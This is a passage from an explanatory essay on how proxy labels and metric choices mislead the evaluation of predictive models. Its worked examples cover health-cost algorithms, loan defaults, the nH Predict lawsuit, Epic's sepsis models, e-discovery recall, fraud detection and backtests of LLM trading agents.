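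The new label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition appears in the data only after someone diagnoses it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, note that high blood pressure and diabetes often go undiagnosed in poorer countries. A count of recorded conditions could fail there for much the same reason that cost failed in the American hospital.

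### Would an ordinary check have caught it?

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that cost would have passed conventional checks as a label, including those for construct validity and predictive validity. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. A proposed target has predictive validity if it predicts other outcomes related to it, as *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) explains.

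Predicted cost is probably a valid predictor of illness if the reviewer pools all the patients, because sick people cost more. In the experiment above, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, more than three times their share. A reviewer could reasonably take that as a good sign and approve the system without checking further.

The argument about construct validity is much weaker. Adebamowo and colleagues write that a reviewer would have endorsed cost as a measure of *use*, the amount of care people receive. But the software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health *needs*. By the paper's own definition, the reviewer should have compared cost with need. Obermeyer and colleagues did roughly that when they compared illness at equal scores, and cost failed the test. Cost would have passed a construct-validity check only if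 the reviewer had substituted use for need or looked only at the average patient. Adebamowo and colleagues first prompt reviewers to ask whether a proxy tracks its construct in every population concerned, but a competent construct-validity check should already include that question.

Adebamowo and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that reviewers should also ask whether the construct is the right one. The hospital's programme was meant to help people, and need is only a stand-in for how much they would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the link between the two as a key assumption that health systems make. A patient with a severe illness that extra nursing can't improve has great need but little to gain, and a perfect measure of need would still rank him near the top. To predict benefit, developers would have to estimate how the same patient would do with and without the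 programme, which is much harder.

### When outcomes are missing

The study had cost data for every patient, but in other settings an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank has repayment records only for applicants whose loans were approved.

Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply for a loan and look alike on the application form. Loan officers meet them, inspect their order books and lend to 200, of whom ten (5%) default. Suppose 200 of the 800 applicants they refuse (25%) would have defaulted. The bank can't observe the default rate for this second group.

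The bank trains a model on the forms and repayment records of its 200 borrowers. The forms contain nothing about order books. The model predicts a 5% default rate, and the prediction is accurate when the bank tests it on similar past loans. The bank drops the interviews and lends to all 1,000 applicants, of whom 210, or 21%, default. If each repaid loan earns $500 and each default costs $4,000, the bank loses $445,000 instead of making the $275,000 profit it expected.

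Counting every refused applicant as a default would be no better. The bank would then have 810 defaults out of 1,000 applicants, and a model trained on them would turn away 600 people whom the officers refused but who would have repaid. From its own records, the bank knows only that between 10 and 810 of the applicants, or 1% to 81%, would have defaulted. It could narrow this range by assuming that refused applicants behave like accepted ones who gave the same answers on the form, but that assumption is false here because the officers chose people using information that the form leaves out.

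The bank could instead lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Fifty such loans would lose about $31,000 on average in this example, far less than the failed launch. But the bank would be lending to people its own officers thought unlikely to repay, and 12 or 13 of the 50 would probably default. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their records with other lenders may help, though the terms of those loans may have been different.

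The sepsis labels that missed unnoticed cases had the same problem. Adebamowo and colleagues describe research that traces biased labels to undertesting. If doctors test one group less often, that group will look healthier than it is, and a model trained on the data will underestimate its members' risk.

A system that predicts court rulings has no judgment to train on when a case settles. If both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle and avoid the cost of a trial, so the cases that reach judgment probably include a disproportionate number of close ones. In February 2025, UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the largest American health insurer, agreed to pay $20.25 million to settle a suit over allegedly improper denials of medical claims, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).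 No court decided whether those denials were improper, so a database of rulings can't show it. A lawyer who uses a system trained on rulings to value a strong claim will get an estimate based mainly on disputes that didn't settle.

### Default or affordability

Repayment could be the wrong thing to predict even if a lender had complete records. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes the usual approach, in which a bank wants to know who is creditworthy and developers instead predict the probability of a missed payment. The developers also have to choose what period the prediction covers. If the label covers only the first year of a loan, a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as a success.

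Default measures whether the lender got its money back on time. Affordability concerns whether the borrower could repay without going without essentials or taking on other debts. Suppose 100 borrowers divide as follows.

| | Could afford the loan | Could not afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 75 | 15 |
| Defaulted | 3 | 7 |

The 15 people at the top right couldn't afford their loans but repaid them anyway, for instance by falling behind on rent or borrowing from someone else. The three at the bottom left had the money but withheld it, perhaps in a dispute over a faulty car. A model that predicted default perfectly would flag the 10 borrowers who defaulted, including those three, and pass the 15 who struggled to repay.

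Default is still a sensible target for some decisions. A bank that misjudges its losses can fail, and a missed payment is easy to record and hard to dispute. Affordability takes more judgement to measure. Lenders would need to know what borrowers spend, which is intrusive, and people disagree about which spending is essential. A nurse might happily give up restaurants and holidays for a year to buy the car that gets her to work. A lender using a cautious affordability model could refuse her the loan and leave her worse off.

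It makes sense for a lender to predict default when estimating its losses and affordability when deciding whether a loan suits the customer. If it uses default for both, it ignores any hardship for the borrower that doesn't cost the lender money. Affordability also has selective labels, since nobody sees how a refused applicant would have coped with the repayments. Whichever target the lender uses, it must still give applicants the true reasons for a refusal.

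### The litigation over nH Predict

A lawsuit over a health insurer's software involves several of these problems, though no trial has yet tested the claims. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65. They cover some care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a tool said to estimate how long a patient will need such care. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

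Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the insurer used an AI tool to cut off care that patients still needed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to the newsletter, the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

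UnitedHealthcare denies that the tool decides coverage. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, the insurer says that medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan the next step.

If the newsletter's description is right, the label deserves scrutiny because past stays show how long people received care, not necessarily how long they needed it. A stay can end because the patient recovered, the insurer stopped paying or the family wanted the patient home. An estimate near the middle of similar patients' stays would also be too short for about half of them, which matters little for planning but a great deal if somebody treats the estimate as a limit. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and staff who missed it could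 be disciplined. If staff did manage stays that way, later records would make the tool look accurate whether or not patients had recovered.

The claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" needs similar care. According to the newsletter, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If an insurer issues 100,000 denials, then about 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so these figures alone are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with the strongest cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but very sick patients may be unable to appeal at all. Federal investigators cited in the newsletter found that 97% of appealed denials processed by naviHealth were overturned, compared with about 95% for denied nursing stays generally. These high rates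 are troubling for the insurers, but the small difference between them is weak evidence against this particular tool.

The court has made only preliminary rulings. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim decided that federal law blocks most of the plaintiffs' claims, The Minnesota Star Tribune reports. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts, because the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. If the policy promised a different kind of review, the plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the tool predicts badly, and even an accurate tool might not protect the insurer.

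On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include records on whether the insurer designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence but does not rule on what that evidence proves.

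In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (August 17, 2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their plans because they expected a proper review of their claims. They want the court to stop UnitedHealth from adding a late defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The overpayment theory itself uses a proxy, since excess premiums are easier to calculate for thousands of people than the harm from losing care. However, the plaintiffs also propose damages for the alleged breach of contract as an alternative.

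Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. If the parties settle before then, this case too will end without a judgment.

### When a proxy is defensible

Developers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they can't avoid proxies. Nobody can observe a patient's need directly, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Courts record judgments, which may or may not be just. Passi and Barocas say that every translation of a goal into data is imperfect, and they don't blame CarCorp's staff for failing to find a perfect one. Cost was a reasonable first choice for the hospital software, since saving money was one of the programme's aims.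 Asking doctors to rate need by hand might have produced a worse label, with each doctor's assumptions built into it.

Some proxies are much better than others, and a better one can reveal harms that the old one hid. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study in which a model used knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. Its measure of severity accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grading did. Reported pain is also a proxy, but it is closer to the target than the radiologists' grading when the goal is to decide who needs relief.

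A proxy is defensible if its developers can state the target separately from the label and show that the label tracks the target for the people the system will affect. CarCorp's staff could have written down at the start that a good lead was one a dealer would finance, and then checked the 500 cut-off against the approvals they did have. A check on the average case isn't enough, because a label can track the target overall and still understate it for one group, as it did in the hospital software. The check also needs a measurement that doesn't share the label's faults. Testing cost against hospital visits would have been a poor check, because people with limited access to care have fewer visits as well as lower costs.

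Developers should be able to explain which cases have no label and why. If they can't say what happened to refused applicants or untested patients, they should limit their claims to people like those in the data. With little extra work, they can also train a few models on different labels and compare whom each one selects. If the selections differ a lot, someone who knows both the field and the data needs to justify the choice of label.

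A system should be used only for purposes the evidence supports. A forecast of cost is a good way to set next year's budget, and a forecast of rulings can help a client decide whether to settle, but neither shows who deserves treatment or who ought to win. Developers also need to recheck the label once the system is in use, because decisions made with it change the data. If a care programme keeps its patients out of hospital, their costs fall, and a model retrained on those costs would rank them as less in need of the programme that is helping them.

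## Accuracy scores and the cost of each kind of error

A model with a well-chosen label can still miss a case or raise a false alarm, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. A missed case of sepsis can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes up a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so it gives both errors the same weight.

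Suppose a hospital runs an alert on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) have the condition it is meant to detect. The alert goes off for 80% of those 200 patients and 10% of the other 9,800.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

The model classifies 8,980 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.8%. A system that never alerts, such as a model that has been switched off, would be 98% accurate because it would classify everyone without the condition correctly, but it would detect no cases.

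Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error separately. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true, here 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. A nurse who answers seven alerts will find about one patient with the condition. Neither figure means much alone, since a system that alerts for everybody has perfect recall.

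The alert's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is much lower here than its 80% recall, though people often confuse the two. Precision is low because of the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients examined. On a ward where 20% of 10,000 patients had the condition, the same model would produce 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones. Its precision would be 67%, even though it would be no better at telling which patients had the condition. A vendor that tests an alert in intensive care and sells it to general wards can therefore quote a higher precision than its customers will get.

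### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Most models give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the score at which the alert goes off. The AUC, which medical papers often write as AUROC, measures how well those scores rank patients across every possible cut-off.

The AUROC doesn't depend directly on the base rate, which helps researchers compare models but makes it a poor guide to how many false alarms staff will face. In their 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But when they set the alert to catch 60% of cases at each site, 20% of flagged patients in Cleveland had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. The share was higher in Oregon, despite the lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common among patients there.

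A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. If it gives 500 patients a 10% risk, about 50 of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every risk by five would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 30% risk would be given a 6% risk, and a doctor might send her home. Conversely, a model that gave all 10,000 patients in the example a 2% risk would match the overall rate but would not help a doctor decide whom to examine.

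Tuttle and colleagues note that the second Epic model's score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a probability. Its meaning also varies by hospital. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

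### How many false alarms is one case worth?

To decide whether an alert is worth having, a hospital has to say how much harm a false alarm does relative to the good of catching a case. It can work this out from the risk at which staff would act. Suppose a doctor would treat a patient whose risk is at least 10% but leave a patient at 9% alone. At exactly 10%, the expected gain from treating must equal the expected harm. If p is that risk, then

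p × gain from treating a true case = (1 − p) × harm from treating someone without the condition.

The harm is therefore p/(1 − p) times the gain. At 10% this is one-ninth, so the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments to treat one patient who needs it. At 20% she accepts only four. Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract false alarms (FP, for false positives) from cases found (TP, for true positives) among n patients:

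net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The alert in the example would help a hospital that acts at a 10% risk but harm one that acts at 20%, even though its accuracy is the same at both. At 10%, the alert scores 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/9, or about +0.005, which is as good as finding 51 true cases among the 10,000 patients with no false alarms. At 20%, it scores 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/4, or −0.0085, which is worse than having no alert, which scores zero.

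Both hospitals could be acting sensibly, since one may respond to an alert with a cheap blood test while the other starts a drug that can damage the kidneys. The break-even point is a p of 14%, the same as the alert's precision, because an average flagged patient has a 14% risk. Acting on every alert therefore makes sense only for staff who would act at that risk or below. The second hospital could still use the model by raising the cut-off, which would normally leave fewer alerts and make a larger share of them true.

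One tool can need more than one value of p. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a feverish young child has a urinary tract infection. The calculator recommends taking urine through a catheter when the risk reaches 2%, and antibiotics when the risk after a urine test reaches 5%. By the formula, the first cut-off implies that one missed infection is as bad as 49 unnecessary catheters, and the second implies that it is as bad as 19 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

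UTICalc's first stage looks poor if judged by accuracy alone. The original version caught about 95% of infections but cleared only about 35% of children without one. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have an infection. On these figures, the calculator would classify about 39% of these children correctly, while a doctor who assumed that none had an infection would be correct for about 93%. The calculator's net benefit at the 2% cut-off is still about 0.054.

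The calculator should be compared with using a catheter on every child, rather than with a net benefit of zero, because a doctor this worried about missed infections could simply do that. That policy has a net benefit of about 0.051. The calculator does slightly better. It spares about 325 uninfected children the procedure but misses three or four infections. A model has to beat the best simple policy, which is often to treat or test everyone when p is very low.

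Anderson and colleagues point out that net benefit adds up benefits and harms linearly, so it can't represent someone who would accept a worse average outcome to avoid a small chance of disaster. They instead assigned a value to each possible course of a child's care and calculated the average. They used this method to compare the original UTICalc, which used a child's race, with a later version that replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infections. The later version made recall significantly more equal between Black children and others, but the average value of the decisions barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

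They conclude that making predictions fairer does not necessarily make outcomes fairer. However, they based the value of each course of care on what insurers or patients might pay for it, so a child's pain from a catheter counts only if it adds to a bill. They also estimated the outcomes with a model of care instead of following the children. The result is better evidence that the two versions cost about the same than that they are equally good for children.

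### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. By the study's counts, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while never alerting would have been correct for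 about 93%.

The University of Michigan's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says the model sorted patients correctly 63% of the time. That figure is the AUROC, which measures how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, though readers could easily mistake it for accuracy.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the same account why the figures differ so much. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores made after clinicians intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis isn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

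According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. The best cut-off does depend on who receives the alert. But the choice of cut-off can't explain an AUROC of 0.63, which covers every cut-off, and a higher one would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at the researchers' cut-off.

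Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients are the strongest evidence in the model's favour, because the study classified them as not having received timely antibiotics. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of them. A hospital might readily accept that ratio if each alert led to a two-minute bedside check, but it would be too high if every alert led to antibiotics.

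### Predicting what doctors already know

A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore evaluated the first Epic model three times on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, each time excluding more of the later predictions. Each test used a patient's highest score up to the cutoff and kept the alert threshold at 6.

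| Predictions counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe illness. In 85% of sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient officially had sepsis. Once the researchers removed predictions made after such orders, the model did no better than chance.

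The model uses antibiotic prescriptions as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the patient's score can rise, and an evaluator who counts that score credits the model with the doctor's judgment. An alert that goes off after the prescription can match the record perfectly but give the doctor no new information. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. It is similar to look-ahead bias in tests of trading systems.

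Sepsis is harder for any model to predict earlier in a stay, when the record contains less data. So Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, basic facts about the patient and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the strictest test, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of Epic's drop could therefore be due to having less data earlier in the stay, but the larger fall suggests that Epic's model also relied on what doctors were doing.

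The strictest test may be a little unfair to the model. A lactate test was the first sign in almost half of these stays, and a doctor can order one before deciding whether a patient has sepsis. But even when the researchers excluded only predictions made after treatment with antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. Becker's Hospital Review reported the study's AUROCs as "accuracy", which hides how bad the results are. An AUROC of 0.53 means that the model ranks patients barely better than chance, but a reader may take 53% accuracy to mean that it is right slightly more than half the time.

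These results came from one hospital, but the model did poorly elsewhere too. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 11 sites and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Scores at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic reported. The two lowest scores came from the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients at each. The alert may have worked worst at hospitals with many very sick patients, which most need a good one.

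Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site. That is a fair objection to judging the current model by the review, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that still run the old one. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

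### The current version

Epic released the second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different type of algorithm, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune it to their own records.

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong and colleagues tested both on the same patients, in 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Depending on the site, the new model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 and the old model's was 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the independent results were close to the company's own. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

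The new model also did well on a test similar to the one the old model had failed in Michigan. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the staff. The Michigan test, by Kamran and colleagues, also counted fluids and defined sepsis differently, but the gap between these scores and the old model's 0.47 is too large to dismiss.

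The recall of 60% somewhat overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as missed, recall there falls from 60% to about 42%.

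Staff could also see the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that cause the patient to count as septic, which would make the model's prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to past levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model.

False alarms are still the main difficulty, and their number depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues ran the new model without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston, where staff couldn't see its scores. They found six false alerts for each true one when they used one score per stay, and 24 when they counted every score over time. The first ratio is still useful to a manager who wants to know how many patients would be on a watch list.

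Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce interruptions. But in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting alerts for eight hours cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one for the same patient. A hospital that mutes alerts should test them with muting on, since that is how its staff will use them.

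By the break-even rule, the new model is worth acting on at Michigan's 13% precision only if staff would respond to a risk of 13% or less. In Oregon, their threshold could be as high as 26%. These conditions are easy to meet when the response is a quick examination, so the model probably gives many hospitals a useful list of patients to check. These figures don't show that fewer patients die. That would take a different kind of study, ideally a randomised trial.

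### Recall in legal document review

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Its lawyers label some as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these examples to classify the rest. A missed document can deprive the other side of evidence. A false positive mostly adds to the reading, but it can also lead the company to disclose a confidential letter it wrote to its lawyer.

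Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. The software returns 12,000, and 7,500 of those are relevant. Precision is 62.5% and recall is 75%. Accuracy is 99.3%, only slightly higher than the 99% that software would score by returning nothing.

Of the 988,000 documents that the software discarded, only 2,500, or 0.25%, are relevant. Lawyers call this percentage elusion. It is low mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with, and it would have been only 1% if the software had returned nothing at all. The lawyers could also say that 99.75% of the discarded documents are irrelevant, but an opponent should ask how many relevant documents there were in total, because the software missed a quarter of them.

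In a real case, nobody knows that total, so the lawyers have to estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded pile. If they read 2,000 documents and find five relevant ones, their best estimate is that about 2,500 relevant documents are missing. But with only five hits, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 800 to 5,800 missing documents, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 90%. A party that reports "75% recall" without a range overstates how precisely it knows the figure.

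Lawyers' estimates of how much they have found are a poor substitute for sampling the documents. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test in which lawyers searched about 40,000 documents for a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. They had been reading the documents their searches returned, so they could judge precision but had almost no way to judge recall.

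No American rule sets a minimum recall. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, considering factors such as the amount at stake, the parties' resources and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. It also requires the lawyer who signs a discovery response to have made a reasonable inquiry. The two sides usually negotiate a protocol that covers how to train the software, when to stop the review and how to sample the remaining documents. If they can't agree, a judge decides.

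A well-known court order from 2018, in a federal antitrust case in Chicago over the price of chicken, described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. But a review could still be adequate with lower recall or inadequate with higher recall, depending on how many documents it had missed and what was in them. The order also required an expert to check a sample without knowing how the software or earlier reviewers had classified each document, so that their decisions couldn't influence the expert's.

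Courts accept less than perfect recall because the last documents are the most expensive to find. If the company in the example had to read another 60,000 documents at $1 each to find 1,500 more relevant ones and raise recall to 90%, each new relevant document would cost $40. The $60,000 total would be trivial in a dispute over $500 million but hard to justify in one over $100,000. The reasoning resembles net benefit in that the judge decides how much unnecessary reading one more relevant document is worth.

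The calculation treats all relevant documents as equally important, and so does recall, because it only counts them. Recall is 75% whether the 2,500 missing documents are all routine meeting invitations or include an email in which an executive admits knowing that the product was dangerous.

The software may be more likely to miss the decisive email than an ordinary one. People who write about something they shouldn't be doing tend to be brief and vague, and "let's not put this in writing" has few words in common with the contracts and reports that the lawyers used as examples. Near-identical copies can also make recall misleading. If 5,000 of the 7,500 documents found are copies of the same monthly report, the software has found far less information than its recall suggests.

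Weighting documents by importance is difficult because nobody knows how important a document is before reading it. The two sides would also disagree about the weights, and the side that holds the documents would want the damaging ones to count for little. Lawyers can instead read the relevant documents found in the sample of the discarded pile and judge whether any would have mattered. Finding five invitations is reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the search missed nothing important. If one of the five were a serious email, that would be a reason to reopen the search even if recall were 90%. Lawyers can also search separately for the people and dates at the centre of the dispute, since a general relevance score may miss them.

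### Weighting fraud by its value

Banks can measure the cost of an error more easily than lawyers can, because each transaction is for a specific amount. Suppose a bank suffers 100 frauds, 95 of $100 each and five of $20,000 each, for a total loss of $109,500. A model that catches all the small frauds and none of the large ones has 95% recall but saves only $9,500, less than 9% of the money, while a model that catches only the five large ones has 5% recall and saves 91%.

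The bank can measure this directly with value-weighted recall:

value-weighted recall = value of the frauds caught ÷ value of all frauds

A bank should also act at a lower risk of fraud when the payment is larger. If checking a transaction costs $25 in staff time and annoyed customers, and a check always stops a fraud, then checking a $100 payment pays for itself only when the chance of fraud is above 25%. For a $20,000 payment, a chance above 0.125% is enough. A bank that uses one cut-off for both will either pester customers over small purchases or let large thefts through. The model's stated risks also need to be calibrated, because the bank multiplies each one by an amount of money. A model that ranks payments well but doubles every risk would lead staff to check many payments that aren't worth checking.

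Weighting by value makes the score much less stable. In this example, each large fraud accounts for 18% of the money, so catching or missing one changes the score by 18 percentage points. If a bank compares two models over a month with few frauds, the difference between their scores may be due only to luck on one large fraud. The bank needs a longer test, or it can report small and large frauds separately.

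The dollar amount is also only a rough measure of harm. Thieves sometimes test a stolen card on a small purchase before making a big one, so stopping a $100 fraud may prevent a $20,000 fraud that never appears in the data. If the bank doesn't refund the loss, $100 can be a week's food for one customer and barely noticeable to another. A bank that wants to limit its own losses can reasonably weight frauds by value. If it also wants to protect its customers, it needs to know who bears each loss and how a wrongly blocked payment affects the customer.

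## Investment results that disappear outside the test

Developers of AI trading systems mostly report returns from a backtest, a simulation that applies a strategy to past prices and adds up what it would have earned. These returns are stated in money, but they are a proxy for what an investor would earn, because nobody can invest in past prices. Finance therefore relies on proxies, as medicine and law do. An investor needs a strategy that makes a profit after costs, at an acceptable risk, and stays within the mandate, the client's limits on what the manager may do. The strategy also has to succeed on data that nobody used to build it.

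### Return, risk and skill

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A strategy that averages 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in its yearly returns, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when Treasury bills pay 4%. Borrowing at that 4% rate to double the position would double both the return above Treasury bills and the standard deviation, so the ratio would stay at 0.5.

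Trading costs can erase much of the gain a strategy shows in a test. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which language models act as analyst, trader and risk manager. Its Sharpe ratio over one year was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Costs are especially damaging to strategies that trade often. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) used an OpenAI model to score the tone of headlines, and the scores weakly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed each day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have wiped out the gain. Only 47 of the 80 core studies of trading systems in *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), reported explicit transaction costs.

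Even a profit after costs may involve no skill, because a portfolio of shares tends to rise when the market does. Investors therefore split a return into two parts. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return beyond what that movement explains:

portfolio return − safe return = alpha + beta × (market return − safe return)

In a year when the market returns 14% and Treasury bills pay 4%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 should return 9%. Anyone can get that by putting half their money in an index fund and half in bills. A trading system with the same beta that also returns 9% has an alpha of zero, and its client could have got the same return more cheaply from the index fund and bills. Researchers often subtract other common sources of return, such as favouring stocks that have recently done well, because investors can also get those without a sophisticated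 system.

### The best of a hundred strategies

Developers usually try many prompts, models and settings before they publish a result. If they report only the best result, its Sharpe ratio can look good just because they picked it from many.

If 100 independent strategies each have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured annual ratios over five years will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy should have a measured ratio of about 2.5 × 0.45, or 1.1, by chance alone. With only one year of data, that ratio would be about 2.5.

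David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). They compare the winner with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce, instead of with zero:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((measured ratio − expected best ratio without skill) ÷ standard error)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard errors into a figure between 0 and 1. Analysts usually want at least 0.95. The standard error also allows for lopsided returns and extreme gains and losses.

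If the best of the 100 trials has a ratio of 1.2, an investor who thought it was the only trial would conclude that luck produces such a result about once in 270 tests. But the best of 100 strategies without skill would reach at least 1.2 about 31% of the time, and the deflated ratio is only about 0.56.

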